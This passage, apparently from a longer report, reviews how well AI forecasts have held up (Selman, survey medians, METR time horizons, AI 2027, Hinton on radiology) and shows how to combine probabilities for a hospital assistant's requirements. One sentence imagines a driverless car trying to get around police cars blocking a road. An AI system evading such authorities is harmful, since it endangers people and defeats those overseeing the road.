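In July 2018 Selman gave Creighton a forecast specifically about machine reasoning. He said that in ten years people would still find machines "very much lacking in understanding", but that in twenty or thirty years (2038 to 2048) machines would probably have built up the knowledge of a young adult.

If knowledge means what someone could write down in an exam, language models reached this level more than ten years early. They can state more facts about law, chemistry and history than almost any young adult can. Selman may still be right if knowledge includes practical knowledge, such as how to carry a full cup through a crowded room. Creighton connected the forecast with growth in the number of facts that reasoning engines could combine, but the progress that overtook it came mostly from networks trained on huge amounts of text.

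The part of Selman's forecast about understanding runs until 2028 and is hard to grade because he didn't specify a test. A machine that does much of the work of proving the Riemann hypothesis is not "very much lacking" in mathematical understanding, but a driverless car that tries to get around police cars blocking a road may well lack some other kind. Since both a believer and a sceptic can count the forecast as correct, it isn't much use for estimating when such systems will exist.

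Questions with definite answers are a better test, and on these most forecasters have recently expected progress to be slower than it was. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 expected AI to solve a famous open problem in about 2054. One example of such a problem was any of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Alpöge and Claude proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, about 28 years earlier than forecast. Alpöge guided the work, so the achievement is slightly different from an AI's solving the problem alone, but that guidance can't account for much of a 28-year error.

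The Forecasting Research Institute's experts did somewhat better. In 2025 they gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The proof is compatible with that forecast, but if the 60% were spread evenly over the 15 years, the chance by the end of 2026 would be only about 6%. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

In spring 2026 the same institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict METR's *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. For an 80% success rate, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a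 preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the increase forecasters had expected over about eight months had happened within three weeks.

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most over 18 months, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. One reason he gives, which explains some of his own errors, is that on many benchmarks an increase from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. If the best model scores 5% and scores double every six months, the best model will score 40% after 18 months. A forecaster who saw the score rise from 5% to 10% and then added five points every six months would predict only 20%. Todd forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems, for the end of 2026, but the best model had reached 94% by September.

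At the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to forecast that year's progress. Their forecasts, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses, were much more accurate than those that had underestimated progress. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the combined forecast as "about right on benchmarks", though the forecast underestimated how fast companies' revenue would grow. The same people gave a median date of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. Their accuracy about 2025 is some reason to take that date seriously, but not a strong one, because predicting a test score a few months ahead mostly requires extending a trend, while the date of human-level AI also depends on abilities that no current test measures.

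Forecasts have also been too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because neural networks would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss. Hinton was nearly right about learned perception, since networks did become very good at particular tasks, such as outlining a tumour on a scan. But he overestimated how much of the job was perception. Radiologists also compare a scan with the patient's history, decide which further images would help, and discuss the findings with other doctors.

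The same website marks four of its five settled forecasts as misses. These include Elon Musk's forecast, made in late 2024, that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then. But the site picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest, and doesn't distinguish a forecast that was a year early from one that was completely wrong. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Todd's advice is more useful. Anyone who assumed that what company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done quite well. Amodei's most ambitious forecast is still open. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, he said in early 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all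 things by 2026 or 2027.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted some developments too early and others too late. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. But if METR's estimate is right, by November 2026 AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Revenue was also ahead of the scenario, which predicted that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at about $65 billion.

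These errors follow a rough pattern. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly models would improve on tests, while the forecasts that proved too early have often been about whole jobs. Todd and most others correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. A hospital assistant that meets the use reading would need progress both on tests and in actual work. Its ability to find and combine evidence in a test could improve faster than the experts' dates imply. Getting every record into a form it can process, and establishing that doctors can rely on it, looks more like the radiologists' case, where forecasts were too early.

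### Combining several requirements

Since no forecast covers the whole system, someone who wants a date has to combine forecasts of its parts. Suppose a forecaster thinks that three things must be true by 2032 for an assistant to meet the use reading across a country's hospitals. Models must reason as well as specialists when they have the right evidence. They must find that evidence reliably in a store of many millions of records. And hospitals must be legally and technically able to let them read the records. Suppose also that the forecaster gives each of these an 80% chance. (The figures are only for illustration.)

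If the three are independent, the chance of all of them is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51.

If success in any one of the three guarantees success in the others, the chance that all three succeed is 80%. The chance could be lower than 51% if success in one made failure in another more likely. For example, very capable models might frighten lawmakers into closing the records. In the worst case, the three 20% chances of failure never overlap, and the chance that all three succeed is 40%.

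In this case the combined chance is probably between 51% and 80%. Reasoning and finding evidence are likely to improve together, because better language models are better at both. Access to records depends mostly on legislators and hospital managers. If AI gains either both abilities or neither, and access is independent of them, the combined chance is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

Listing more requirements can make almost anything look unlikely. Ten independent requirements at 80% each give about 11%, and splitting one requirement into three can lower the figure further. A forecast that considers only the models and ignores access to records can be too optimistic. A safer method is to estimate each chance assuming the earlier requirements have been met. For example, if machines could demonstrably find what doctors miss, patients and doctors would have a much stronger reason to demand access to hospital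 records, so the chance that hospitals open them might well be higher than 80%.
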